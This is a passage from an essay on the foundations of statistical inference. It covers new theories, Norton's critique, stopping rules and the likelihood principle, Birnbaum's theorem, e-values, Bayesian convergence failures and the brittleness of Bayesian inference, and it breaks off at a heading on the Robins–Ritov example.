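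Suppose a physicist in 1900 gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and "some other theory" 0.1. To update on the drift in Mercury's orbit, the physicist would need to know how probable the drift was under "some other theory", which depends on theories that nobody had yet invented. When general relativity arrived, the physicist could give it part of the 0.1. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much, because it covers learning that something is true, not thinking of a new theory.

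The physicist could still compare the two theories with a Bayes factor, but that wouldn't show how probable either is. It also couldn't show that both are wrong, which is why Gelman and Shalizi check their models in a separate step.

In principle, a Bayesian could include every hypothesis from the start. A *Solomonoff inductor* considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs higher priors. *Against strong bayesianism* objects that such a reasoner would be simulating every possible universe, which is nothing like thinking. One reader replied that a book about optics doesn't improve eyesight but can help people work out when a straight line only looks bent. The ideal may likewise help us notice errors, though it doesn't tell us how to think of a new theory.

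### Is there one logic of induction?

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton argues that no single set of rules could cover all inductive reasoning. A rule of induction has to treat some logically possible outcomes as unlikely, and whether that is right depends on the facts. In the haemophilia example, the mechanism of inheritance justifies the prior of 1/2. Norton is happy to use Bayesian methods in such cases and calls them "a wonderful instrument".

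Probabilities that no facts justify can produce absurd results. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen asked why there is anything at all. He argued that only one possible world has nothing in it and infinitely many have something, so if we spread probability evenly over them, an empty world has a probability of zero. Norton thinks it is a fallacy to draw such a strong conclusion from so little.

He also has a more formal argument. Suppose the police know that an art thief is in Boston, New York or Philadelphia. A logic of evidence that uses only the logical relations between these claims must treat the cities alike and give each a probability of 1/3. If the police list ten possible hideouts in each city, the probabilities stay the same. But if someone working for the thief divides Boston into 1,000 hideouts and leaves the other cities with ten each, Boston's probability rises to 1,000/1,020,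 or 98%. Dividing New York this way instead would give New York the 98%.

The police can ignore the extra hideouts only because they know something about cities and thieves that doesn't follow from logic alone. Norton's *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* generalizes the point beyond probability. Any system that uses no outside information either remains open to this manipulation or ends up giving every claim the same support.

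Bayesian explanations of why we should prefer simple hypotheses also depend on a choice of prior that the rules of probability don't settle. Suppose 10 simple hypotheses and 100 complicated ones fit the data equally well. If each group gets half the prior probability, split evenly among its members, each simple hypothesis is ten times as probable as each complicated one. If all 110 get equal shares, the simple ones have no advantage.

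The argument is a serious problem for objective Bayesians who hope to derive the correct prior from logic alone. Subjective Bayesians don't expect to derive it that way, but Norton replies that their posterior then mixes evidence with opinion. He says the same argument applies to any measure we use to isolate the support that comes from evidence.

Norton thinks probability can also be the wrong measure of support. Suppose the police had first considered Pittsburgh as well, and then learned that the thief is in an East Coast port, which rules Pittsburgh out. The claim "Boston or Pittsburgh" now has a probability of 1/3, the same as "Boston". Norton suggests a different measure, which gives 1/3 to "Boston" but only 1/6 to "Boston or Pittsburgh", because the second claim includes a city that the evidence rules out. A Bayesian will answer that nobody should pay less for a bet on "Boston or Pittsburgh"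 than for one on "Boston". That is surely right about bets, but Norton's measure is meant to show how closely a claim matches the evidence, which needn't determine how much we should bet on it.

He is also unimpressed by the Dutch book argument and Cox's theorem, because the premises of a valid proof must be at least as strong as its conclusion. Someone who doubts that beliefs must be probabilities can therefore reasonably doubt one of the premises. But the same point applies to every valid proof, so it doesn't show that the premises are wrong.

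Norton's own account has a difficulty too, because it relies on facts that we usually learn by induction. He says in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that Hume's problem disappears once we give up universal rules of induction, since particular facts then justify each inference. But if the police search New York because the thief has hidden there before, they need some reason to think that thieves return to old hiding places, and that reason will come from other cases.

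## Should the reason for stopping an experiment matter?

Norton's art thief example shows that what the evidence supports can depend on facts outside the data. Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether the experimenter's reason for stopping is one of these facts.

Berger imagines two scientists who watch the same experiment and stop it at the same moment. Suppose they are testing the tea-tasting student and stop after 9 right answers and 3 mistakes. One scientist had planned to pour 12 cups, and the other had planned to continue until the third mistake. Each calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that the student is guessing.

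Under the 12-cup plan, the p-value is the probability of 9 or more right answers out of 12:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4096 = 299/4096 = 0.073

Under the three-mistake plan, it is the probability of 9 or more right answers before the third mistake. This happens if the first 11 cups include at most two mistakes:

(1 + 11 + 55) / 2048 = 67/2048 = 0.033

(Berger prints 0.0338, which is a small error.) At the usual 5% level, one scientist has found significant evidence of skill and the other hasn't, although they watched the same student taste the same cups.

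A Bayesian draws the same conclusion under either plan. The likelihood under the 12-cup plan is 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³. Under the three-mistake plan, the last cup must be a mistake, so the 9 right answers must fall among the first 11 cups, and the likelihood is 55 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³. The likelihoods differ only by a factor of 4, which cancels when the Bayesian rescales the posterior. With a uniform prior, the probability that the student does better than guessing is 95.4% under both plans.

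Berger extends the example to a researcher whose result is 2 standard errors from zero after 100 observations. If the researcher had always meant to stop there, the result is significant. But if a disappointing result would have led to another 100 observations, there were two chances of a false alarm, and using the ordinary threshold of 1.96 both times would give an error rate of about 8%. To keep it at 5%, the threshold must rise to 2.18, so the result is no longer significant. The researcher collects the second 100 and reaches 2.2, which is above the new threshold. The statistician then learns that the researcher would have continued again if a grant had been renewed. A possible third test raises the threshold further, so whether 2.2 is significant now depends on the grant committee's decision.

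A frequentist can accept the joke, because a researcher who would have continued the experiment has more chances to be wrong.

### The likelihood principle

The Bayesian's indifference to the plan follows from the *likelihood principle*. Under this principle, the results of two experiments concerning the same θ carry the same evidence about θ if their likelihoods are proportional.

Rougier proves that this makes the stopping rule irrelevant. After each cup, the experimenter decides whether to continue, possibly based on the answers so far. The probability of the whole record is then the probability of the student's answers multiplied by the probability of the experimenter's decisions. Only the first of these probabilities depends on θ, so changing the stopping rule multiplies the likelihood by a constant without changing its shape. In an example Rougier borrows from Basu, ten coin tosses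 come out T, H, T, T, H, H, T, H, H, H. The experimenter might have planned to stop after ten tosses, at the sixth head, at three heads in a row, or when heads led tails by two. All four plans would have ended at the tenth toss, and by the likelihood principle the tosses provide the same evidence under each plan.

Sosa and colleagues add the condition that the stopping rule must not depend on the unknown parameter itself. If the experimenter stopped because a colleague said that the student could see the milk jug, the decision to stop would also be evidence, and a Bayesian would have to include it.

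Frequentist methods violate the principle, because p-values and coverage depend on the probabilities of results that did not occur. Savage first heard that stopping rules were irrelevant from George Barnard in 1952, and thought it scandalous that a statistician could propose something so obviously wrong. Ten years later he could "scarcely believe that some people resist an idea so patently right". (Critics also complain that the principle discards known sampling probabilities, which is a separate dispute.)

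### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two principles that most frequentists accepted. *Conditionality* is the principle that if chance decides which of two experiments is performed, the result provides the same evidence as if nobody had considered the other experiment. This is why the employee with the new instrument should report that instrument's variance. According to *sufficiency*, a summary of the data contains all the evidence about θ if, given the summary, the remaining details have the same probabilities whatever θ is. In particular, if two outcomes of one experiment are equally probable for every θ, they provide the same evidence about θ.

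Rougier gives a short version of the proof, which we can apply to the tea example. Suppose the experimenter draws a card to choose a plan, with probability 1/5 for the 12-cup plan and 4/5 for the three-mistake plan.

1. The probability of drawing the 12-cup plan and then getting 9 right answers is 1/5 × 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³, or 44 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³.
2. The probability of drawing the three-mistake plan and then getting 9 right answers is 4/5 × 55 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³, which is also 44 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³.
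3. The two outcomes are equally probable for every θ, so by sufficiency they carry the same evidence.
4. By conditionality, each outcome carries the same evidence as it would if the experimenter had simply chosen that plan and never drawn a card.
5. So 9 right answers and 3 mistakes carry the same evidence under both plans.

The argument works for any two results with proportional likelihoods, if the cards are given suitable probabilities. Rougier concludes that a frequentist who accepts both principles but rejects their consequence is "either illogical or obtuse".

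Birnbaum himself later rejected the consequence. He thought that a measure of evidence should help control the probability of being misled, and that likelihoods could not do this in general. He eventually accepted the likelihood principle only for comparisons between two specific values of θ chosen in advance.

### Is the proof sound?

Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, argues that the proof applies its two principles in incompatible ways. In the experiment with the cards, a frequentist who ignores which card came up averages the two p-values, which gives

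1/5 × 0.073 + 4/5 × 0.033 = 0.041

This average is the same for both outcomes, as sufficiency requires. But under conditionality we use only the plan on the card, which gives 0.073 for one outcome and 0.033 for the other. Mayo says we can do either calculation, but we can't do both at once and conclude that 0.073 and 0.033 represent the same evidence. She thinks a frequentist who accepts conditionality should never average over the cards, especially since no card was actually drawn.

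The statistician Philip Dawid replied in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) that Mayo has confused Birnbaum's conditionality principle with a weaker one due to David Cox. Cox's principle is to replace the averaged answer with the one for the actual plan. Birnbaum's is that the evidence is the same with and without the cards, and it leaves open how to measure that evidence. Dawid agrees that the likelihood principle doesn't follow from Cox's version, but says this has nothing to do with Birnbaum's theorem.

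Dawid seems to be right about the logic. If a frequentist always uses the plan on the card, two outcomes of one experiment that are equally probable for every θ get different p-values, which violates Birnbaum's sufficiency principle. Mayo's way of doing statistics is consistent, but it avoids the theorem by limiting where sufficiency applies. Dawid thinks it is logically sound to deny that one of Birnbaum's principles always holds, though he says that doing so "reeks of adhockery". He also suggests that stopping rules might still be irrelevant even if we weaken the principles.

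In another reply with the same title, Evans (2014) finds a different gap. The proof links the two tea results in three steps, two by conditionality and one by sufficiency. Neither principle links them directly, so Evans says that Birnbaum must also assume that we accept every equivalence we can reach by chaining the two principles together.

If two results each carry the same evidence as a third, it seems harmless to conclude that they carry the same evidence as each other. Rougier's proof makes this chaining automatic by treating evidence as a function of the experiment and its outcome. But Basu's example of mothers' and daughters' heights shows why a frequentist might hesitate. A strong form of conditionality lets us condition on either group, so chaining makes the two analyses equivalent even though they gave different estimates. Evans points out that chaining conditionality with itself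 is enough to produce the likelihood principle, without sufficiency. His objection is best taken as a reason to distrust the strong form of conditionality.

Evans, a Bayesian, thinks Bayesians don't need the theorem, because with a proper prior the posterior depends on the data only through the likelihood. The theorem matters mainly as an argument against frequentists, who can resist it by giving up one of its premises. Evans and Mayo agree that the theorem gives no reason to stop checking models, because the likelihood principle applies only once we have accepted a model.

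### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

The strongest reason to reject the likelihood principle comes from an experiment designed to mislead. Suppose a company has a sleeping pill with no effect. It tests one person at a time and stops as soon as the average extra sleep is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In Mayo's version, the experiment ends after 169 observations. If the pill's trial ended there with a positive result, the average would be about 0.15 hours of extra sleep. A Bayesian with a flat prior would report a 95% credible interval from just above 0 to 0.30 hours, and a 97.5% probability that the pill works. The report would be the same if the company had planned from the start to test 169 people.

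But the company was certain to get a result like this eventually. By the *law of the iterated logarithm*, the running average, measured in standard errors, will exceed √(2 ln ln n) again and again as the number of people n grows. This threshold passes 1.96 at about 920 people and grows without limit. Success could take a long time, since the company would have succeeded with only about 37% of useless pills after 100 people and about half after 1,000. But if it never gives up, its flat-prior interval will eventually exclude the true value. Cox thought examples like this were enough to refute the likelihood principle.

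People do use such rules. Companies often run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page by showing each to some of their visitors. According to *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), common practice includes stopping when the credible interval excludes zero, or when the probability that the new version is better passes some threshold.

### A limit on misleading evidence

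Bayesians reply that the fault lies in the flat prior. The company could test the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero against an alternative that spreads a proper prior over other effects. Imagine listing every sequence of results at which the Bayes factor against zero first reaches some number k. Each of these sequences is at least k times as probable under the alternative as it is if the effect is zero. Their total probability under the alternative can't exceed 1, so if the effect is zero,

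P(the Bayes factor ever reaches k) ≤ 1/k

A useless pill has at most a 5% chance of ever producing a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of its working, however long the company keeps testing it. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage pointed this out in a 1963 paper, where they told psychologists that they could properly collect data "until a point has been proven or disproven".

The bound holds because in a larger sample the average must be more standard errors from zero to reach the same Bayes factor. If the prior for the pill's effect is normal with a standard deviation of one hour, the average after n people must be about √(ln n + 2 ln k) standard errors from zero to reach a Bayes factor of k. For a factor of 20, this is 3.35 standard errors after 169 people and 3.90 after 10,000, while √(2 ln ln n) is still only 2.1 after 10,000. The company's result of 1.96 standard errors after 169 people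 gives a Bayes factor of 0.52, which slightly favours the hypothesis that the pill does nothing.

The Bayes factor depends a good deal on the width of the prior. In a study of a reading app with a p-value of 0.034, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) finds that the Bayes factor starts to favour no effect at about 173 pupils per group if the prior's standard deviation is 1, but only at about 4,283 if the standard deviation is 0.2. The 1/k bound holds for both priors.

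*The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm* (2026) explains the contrast in terms of priors. A boundary low enough that the data keep crossing it corresponds to a prior with infinite mass, and raising the boundary just enough makes the prior proper.

A proper prior is not enough by itself, though. Suppose the Bayesian uses the normal prior with a standard deviation of one hour but gives no separate probability to an effect of exactly zero. After 169 people, the credible interval excludes zero if the average is 1.97 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, so the company is still certain to succeed. The protection comes from giving zero its own probability, as Jeffreys did for the law that the sun always rises. A Bayesian who declines to do so can reply that no pill has an effect of exactly zero, and that the intervals still contain the true effect 95% of the time on average over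 the prior, but the strength of that second point depends on how good the prior is.

### When nobody believes the prior

In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued that stopping when the results look good is no problem for Bayesians. He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with effects drawn from the prior, and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. The odds were still calibrated. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1, for example, the favoured hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as the other. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald prove in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) that this holds for any stopping rule, as long as the prior doesn't depend on the rule.

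Rouder's result depends on drawing the effects from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated the simulations with a popular default prior, the Cauchy distribution, which gives much more probability to huge effects than a normal distribution does. In their example, a new fertilizer may change the height of wheat, and heights have a standard deviation of one metre. The odds were calibrated when effects were drawn from the Cauchy prior. When the true effect was fixed at 30 centimetres, the odds were still roughly right if every experiment had 10 observations, but they were clearly too high if experiments could stop early once the odds reached 10 to 1.

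A Bayesian who believes the Cauchy prior can dismiss this test, because the test uses only one effect size and the prior allows for many. But the same prior gives a probability of more than one in twenty that a fertilizer adds at least 6 metres to corn that normally grows to 2 metres. De Heide and Grünwald also looked at a default prior for coins, which makes a heads rate within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as probable as one between 0.49 and 0.51. Anyone who believed this prior should accept a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses a dollar in the second. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior whether they would take the bet, and most refused.

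De Heide and Grünwald accept that someone who would bet on their prior can ignore the stopping rule. But they note that even de Finetti and Savage considered personal probabilities vague, which is a reason to check what happens under slightly different priors. Some default priors also depend on the planned design, so a Bayesian who uses one violates the likelihood principle too.

The 1/k bound also weakens when the null hypothesis allows more than one value. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin's heads rate is either 0.5 or 0.9, with prior probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the alternative is that the rate is 0.8. If the rate is really 0.9, the null hypothesis is true, but a typical result of 18 heads in 20 tosses gives a Bayes factor of 45 against it. The bound still holds on average over the null hypothesis's prior, but only because that prior makes 0.9 so improbable.

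The full bound still holds in some common problems. Suppose we test whether an average is zero without knowing the spread of the measurements. A standard improper prior for the spread gives a Bayes factor that satisfies the bound whatever the spread is. This requires a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the units of measurement, so "stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20" is allowed but "stop when the sum of squares reaches 20" isn't. Hendriksen and colleagues advise more caution in a clinical trial than in exploratory work, where a false alarm does less harm.

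### Betting against the null hypothesis

E-values use the same bound but don't require anyone to believe a prior. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) defines an e-value as a number, calculated from the data, that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the money a gambler has after starting with 1 dollar and making bets that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true.

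In the tea example, the gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets at even odds on each cup. The gambler can divide all the money between "right" and "wrong" according to Laplace's rule of succession, which puts half on each for the first cup and two thirds on "right" after one right answer. After 9 right answers and 3 mistakes, in any order, the gambler has 1.43 dollars. This is the Bayes factor for the uniform prior against guessing, and it is the same for both scientists' plans. A 1939 theorem of Jean Ville shows that if the student is only guessing, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever having 20 dollars. A second laboratory can continue betting with the first one's winnings, even if it ran its experiment only because the first result looked promising.

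If the null hypothesis allows several values, the gambler plays a separate game against each and reports the smallest final balance. After the 18 heads in 20 tosses, a gambler betting on 0.8 has 756 dollars in the game against 0.5 but only 48 cents in the game against 0.9. The e-value is therefore 0.48, whereas the Bayes factor was a misleading 45.

The betting strategy doesn't have to represent a theory of how the data arose. For example, if a file-compression program shortens a string of supposedly random bits by 10 bits, the e-value against randomness is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, even if nobody believes the program describes how the bits were produced. But the e-value still depends on the strategy. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar and never bets will always have 1 dollar, however false the null hypothesis is.

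This protection requires stronger evidence. After 169 people, the pill's average must be 3.35 standard errors from zero to give an e-value of 20 with the normal prior, while an ordinary test with a planned sample of 169 requires only 1.96. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) makes a similar point in defending a frequentist method that openly violates the likelihood principle. To satisfy the principle, the method would have to allow for every possible stopping rule, which would make its conclusions less precise. Researchers who know their stopping rule need not accept that loss. A committed Bayesian would answer that these researchers lose nothing by ignoring the rule, because it gives them no information about the pill.

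## Does a Bayesian always converge on the truth?

Bayesians usually expect enough data to bring them all to the truth, even if they ignore the stopping rule or start from different priors. Several theorems support this, but their conditions become harder to meet as the number of unknowns grows.

### Why Bayesians expect to converge

Joseph Doob proved the most general result in 1949. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, states it for independent observations from a single unknown distribution. Under mild technical conditions, any prior leads to a consistent posterior for every possible truth, except perhaps for a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

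The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* applies to smooth models with few parameters. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues explain in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* that if the prior density is continuous and positive everywhere, all Bayesian methods eventually agree with each other and with the best frequentist ones. In the tea example, after 900 right answers out of 1,200, the 95% credible interval from the uniform prior and the usual large-sample confidence interval differ by less than 0.001 at each end.

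Doob's exception can cover many values of θ, because the prior determines what falls under it. A Bayesian who is certain that θ is 0.5 gives probability zero to all other values, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that this person will converge on the truth if θ has any other value. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whom Zaffora Blando quotes in *Pride and Probability*, thought it inappropriate for Bayesians to worry that the truth might be in their own exceptional set, because "The measure in question is your degree of belief." That is a good answer to someone who holds the prior, but it gives other people no reason to trust that prior.

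A critic might also suspect that Bayesians can dismiss any failure to converge by assigning it probability zero. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) shows that, for priors a computer could calculate, the data sequences on which a Bayesian converges are those that satisfy standard mathematical definitions of randomness. The exceptions are therefore not arbitrary, but "random" here still means random according to the prior.

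### A prior that includes the truth and still misses it

Spreading the prior over every hypothesis solves this problem when each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die. In 1963 the statistician David Freedman showed that the posterior then converges on the truth as long as the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. With infinitely many possible outcomes, the posterior may not converge on the truth even if the prior meets this condition.

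Freedman's constructions are elaborate, but a simpler example shows how they work. A machine tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and prints the number of tosses, so it prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. A Bayesian who sees only the numbers gives a prior probability of 1/2 to the false theory that the coin lands heads a quarter of the time. The other half of the prior is spread over a list of theories, each correct except that it says the machine never prints a certain number. The first theory excludes 1, the second excludes 2, and so on. Theories far enough down the list are as close to the truth as we like, so the prior doesn't exclude the truth. But each theory on the list is refuted as soon as the machine prints the number that theory excludes.

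The theory that the machine never prints 10 gains on the false theory by a factor of about 4/3 per observation. A 10 appears about once in 1,024 observations, and over that many observations the theory gains a factor of about 10¹²⁸. If its prior probability was below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a 10 will almost certainly refute it before it catches up with the false theory. If the prior falls steeply enough along the list, the later theories are also refuted before they catch up, and the posterior converges on the wrong coin. With a prior that fell more gently, the posterior would have converged on the truth.

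Critics objected that only someone who already knew the truth could construct a prior like this. Freedman replied in 1965 by proving that, among all possible pairs of a truth and a prior, those for which the posterior converges on that truth form a *meagre* set. Roughly, a meagre set is the union of a sequence of sets, each with so many gaps that every region, however small, contains a smaller region with none of that set's points. For the other pairs, the posterior typically keeps shifting and never settles.

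Kleijn thinks the right conclusion is that a condition was missing, and that Lorraine Schwartz had already found it by 1965. Schwartz required the prior to give positive probability to hypotheses within any Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. There must also be statistical tests that can distinguish the truth from hypotheses further away. The machine example violates the first requirement, because every theory on the list gives probability zero to a number that does appear, which makes its divergence infinite. (Schwartz's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn describes measurements from an interval of known width but unknown position, where the divergence between any two positions is infinite and the posterior still converges.)

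A frequentist can use Schwartz's theorem to choose a prior, but a subjective Bayesian may refuse to, because the prior is supposed to express beliefs. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* suggests that such a Bayesian would take a failure of consistency as a sign that the prior misstated those beliefs. It also warns against simply adding probability to the case where consistency fails, because this can destroy consistency elsewhere.

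### Measurements with an unknown error distribution

*Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) describes a failure that Persi Diaconis and Freedman found in 1986 in a much more ordinary problem. Someone repeatedly measures an unknown quantity θ without knowing how the errors are distributed. The prior for θ is normal. The prior for the error distribution is a *Dirichlet process*, which spreads probability over whole distributions and is centred here on the Cauchy distribution. For some smooth, symmetrical error distributions that peak at zero, the posterior keeps swinging between a positive value and a negative one, and never settles on the true value of θ, which is 0.

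A Dirichlet process, however, produces distributions made up of separate points, so it leads us to expect exact repetitions. Real measurements don't repeat exactly, and without repetitions the calculation treats the errors as if they came straight from the Cauchy distribution. Suppose a tenth of the errors are very close to zero, and the rest are split equally between values near −3 and values near 3. A Cauchy distribution fits these data best if it is centred at about 2.7 or −2.7, and which of the two fits better depends on chance imbalances in the data. The posterior behaves as it did for the fair coin when the only candidate rates were 0.2 and 0.8. The plain average of the measurements, by contrast, converges on 0.

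Linero (2026) came across one such failure as a reviewer, and argues in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* that they aren't confined to contrived problems. Suppose an analyst is estimating the distribution of waiting times at a clinic and has a rough guess about it. With a Dirichlet process, the guess counts as α extra observations. The analyst doesn't know how far to trust the guess, and so gives α its own prior, an exponential distribution with mean 1.

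No two waiting times are equal, and in this model the absence of ties is evidence that α is large. By Linero's formula, α grows in proportion to the number of observations and is about 470 after 1,000. The posterior therefore converges on a mixture of 32% guess and 68% truth. If the guess is that half of patients wait less than ten minutes, and the true figure is 90%, the analyst will settle on 77%. The posterior converges on the guess if the prior for α is a half-Cauchy, which has a heavier tail, and on the truth if it is a half-normal, which has a lighter one.

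A committed Bayesian can say that the analyst never believed this prior, since it implies that waiting times will repeat exactly. The prior is then much like a model that excludes the truth, though it includes distributions as close to the truth as we like. But an analyst could easily choose it for convenience and assume that its broad coverage made it safe. Linero suggests choosing α by how well the resulting model predicts held-out data, but this isn't Bayesian inference.

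### One million cells

A posterior can also be consistent but converge far too slowly. Suppose a population is divided into a million cells of equal size, each with its own unknown success rate. To estimate the overall rate, we give the cells' rates independent uniform priors. We then make one observation in each of 100 randomly chosen cells and get 80 successes.

The expected rate rises to 2/3 in the 80 cells with a success and falls to 1/3 in the 20 with a failure. It stays at 1/2 in the other 999,900. The posterior mean of the overall rate is therefore

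(999,900 × 1/2 + 80 × 2/3 + 20 × 1/3) / 1,000,000 = 0.50001

A frequentist would estimate 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.04, however many cells there were.

Each uniform prior treats all rates in its cell as equally likely, but together the priors imply near certainty about the average. Before any data, they give a 95% probability that the overall rate is between 0.4994 and 0.5006. If we observed every cell once and 80% of the observations were successes, the estimate of the overall rate would still be only 0.60. At the same success rate, reaching 0.79 would take 58 observations in every cell, or 58 million in total.

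A different prior solves the problem. We first draw a common rate from a uniform distribution, and then draw each cell's rate from a distribution with that mean, so the cells can still differ. Every observation is now evidence about the common rate, whose posterior mean after 80 successes in 100 cells is 81/102, or about 0.79.

### Every average at once

The LessWrong post *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* uses a similar problem to argue against the ideal of a single prior that represents everything a person believes. In its example, 80 of 100 patients survive, and the patients differ in so many biological measurements that almost no two have the same combination. The post solves the problem by assuming a common survival rate, but then raises the question of subgroups.

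Suppose a complicated rule divides the million cells into two equal halves, with average success rates of 0.95 and 0.65. After one observation in each of 10,000 cells, there will be about 4,750 successes out of 5,000 in the first half and 3,250 out of 5,000 in the second. The prior with a common rate still gives an estimate of about 0.80 for both halves, because under that prior the cells' departures from the common rate are independent and almost cancel out over 500,000 cells.

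We could give each half its own common rate, but another rule would pick out a different half, and there are 2^1,000,000 possible subgroups. A frequentist only needs to average the observations from the subgroup of interest. The post's author doesn't know how to build a prior that could do the same for even 100 complicated subgroups, let alone all of them.

Ritov and colleagues give a more formal result about estimating an unknown signal from noisy data. A frequentist can estimate any of a large class of weighted averages of the signal with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A Bayesian can match this rate for any particular average by designing a prior for it. But whichever single prior the Bayesian chooses for the whole signal, the estimates of some averages will converge more slowly.

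The post concedes that a Bayesian needn't learn every average. Some rules are so ridiculous that its author wouldn't believe a 90% success rate in the subgroup even after seeing data from a million patients. But there may still be too many reasonable rules for one prior. A reader replied that Bayesian theory is meant for a logically omniscient reasoner. The reader asked for an example in which such a reasoner, with all our knowledge in the prior, would get the wrong answer, but the subgroup argument doesn't provide one.

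The frequentist's advantage also holds only for rules chosen without looking at the outcomes. Someone who has seen the data could define a subgroup that leaves out every cell with a failure, and its observed success rate would be 100%. A prior that limits how much large subgroups can differ protects against this mistake, though it delays discovering real differences.

### Belot's charge of overconfidence

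Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, accuses Bayesians of a kind of arrogance, because they must be certain that they will converge on the truth even in problems where failure is typical. In his main example, a Bayesian sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. The Bayesian has to judge whether the whole sequence has some property, such as repeating a pattern forever, which no finite number of digits can settle.

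Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever digits the Bayesian has seen so far, some further digits would make the Bayesian think a repeating sequence more probable than not, and others would make the Bayesian think it less probable than not. An adversary can therefore alternate between the two kinds of digits forever, and the Bayesian will never settle on an answer. Belot proves that for any open-minded prior, the sequences on which the Bayesian succeeds form a meagre set, even though the Bayesian gives probability zero to failing.

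Belot acknowledges that other methods would do no better. He objects that a Bayesian can't admit the danger. A Bayesian who says, "I'll use this prior, but there is some chance it will mislead me for ever," is being incoherent, even though the statement seems reasonable.

Belot's argument depends on using meagre sets to measure how common failure is. Zaffora Blando points out that the sequences in which the share of 1s approaches one half also form a meagre set, yet they have probability one for a fair coin. By Belot's standard, the share of 1s in a typical sequence doesn't approach one half, but nobody should expect that of a fair coin. Belot can reply that his standard at least doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, while the Bayesian's reassurance comes entirely from their own prior. Zaffora Blando also proves that for several classes of simpler questions, in which small differences between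 sequences have little effect on the answer, success is typical by both standards.

Doob's theorem assumes *countable additivity*, which extends the rule for adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims from finite to infinite lists. De Finetti and Savage didn't require it, and Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, argues that Bayesians who give it up can be modest by allowing some chance that they will never converge. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, object that such a person may become certain of a falsehood and be unable to tell this from becoming certain of a truth. Admitting the possibility beforehand wouldn't help them make better decisions.

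The simplest reply is that nobody ever sees an infinite sequence. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that Belot's concerns largely disappear if we consider large but finite numbers of observations. This reply seems right for a question that no finite amount of data could answer, but it helps less against Freedman's examples, where the Bayesian also mispredicts the next observation. In the machine example, the chance of a 1 is one half, but the Bayesian's estimate approaches one quarter.

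### Nearly identical models, opposite conclusions

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) finds that when there are finitely many possible outcomes, a slightly wrong model or prior leads to only slightly wrong conclusions. Suppose a bag contains 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn from the bag lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is 0.91, and miscounting the coins by two barely changes this.

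The results can be very different for continuous measurements. In one of their examples, two analysts want to estimate the mean of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Each uses a model with one parameter and a uniform prior, and higher parameter values make higher measurements more probable. The models are identical except for measurements in a narrow gap around 0.5. There, the second analyst's model has about a billionth of the first's probability density unless the parameter is at least 0.999. The gap can be so narrow that the two models give almost the same probability to every event.

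A measurement then falls inside the gap. The first analyst estimates a mean of 0.5. The second concludes that the parameter is almost certainly above 0.999, so the mean must be close to 1. With a similar change, a third analyst could conclude that the mean is close to 0. Owhadi and colleagues prove that under weak conditions, changes as small as we like can move a posterior estimate to either end of its possible range. More data don't prevent this if the measurements are precise enough.

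One objection is that only someone who knew the measurement could have put the gap in the right place. Owhadi and colleagues answer that when statisticians check how much their conclusions could change across a range of priors, the worst prior always depends on the data.

Another fair objection is that the models aren't really close. They give similar probabilities to all events, but Bayes' rule works with ratios, and for most parameter values the probabilities they give the actual measurement differ by a factor of a billion. Owhadi and colleagues try limiting this difference. They estimate the probability that a measurement exceeds 0.75, using priors whose highest estimate before the data is 0.5. If every hypothesis must give the data a probability within a factor of 2 of some reference value, the highest posterior estimate is 0.8. With a factor of 10, it is 0.99. If all the hypotheses give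 the data the same probability, the estimate can't change, so nobody can learn anything from the data. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

These figures are worst cases, and Owhadi and colleagues accept that such bounds are "not the sole measure of robustness". *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the problem doesn't seem to be mainly due to Bayesian methods. Owhadi and colleagues also suggest asking how probable it is, before anyone sees the data, that two priors will lead to very different conclusions. The second analyst would then have to choose in advance where to put the gap, and the measurement would probably miss it.

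## Should known sampling probabilities matter? The Robins–Ritov example

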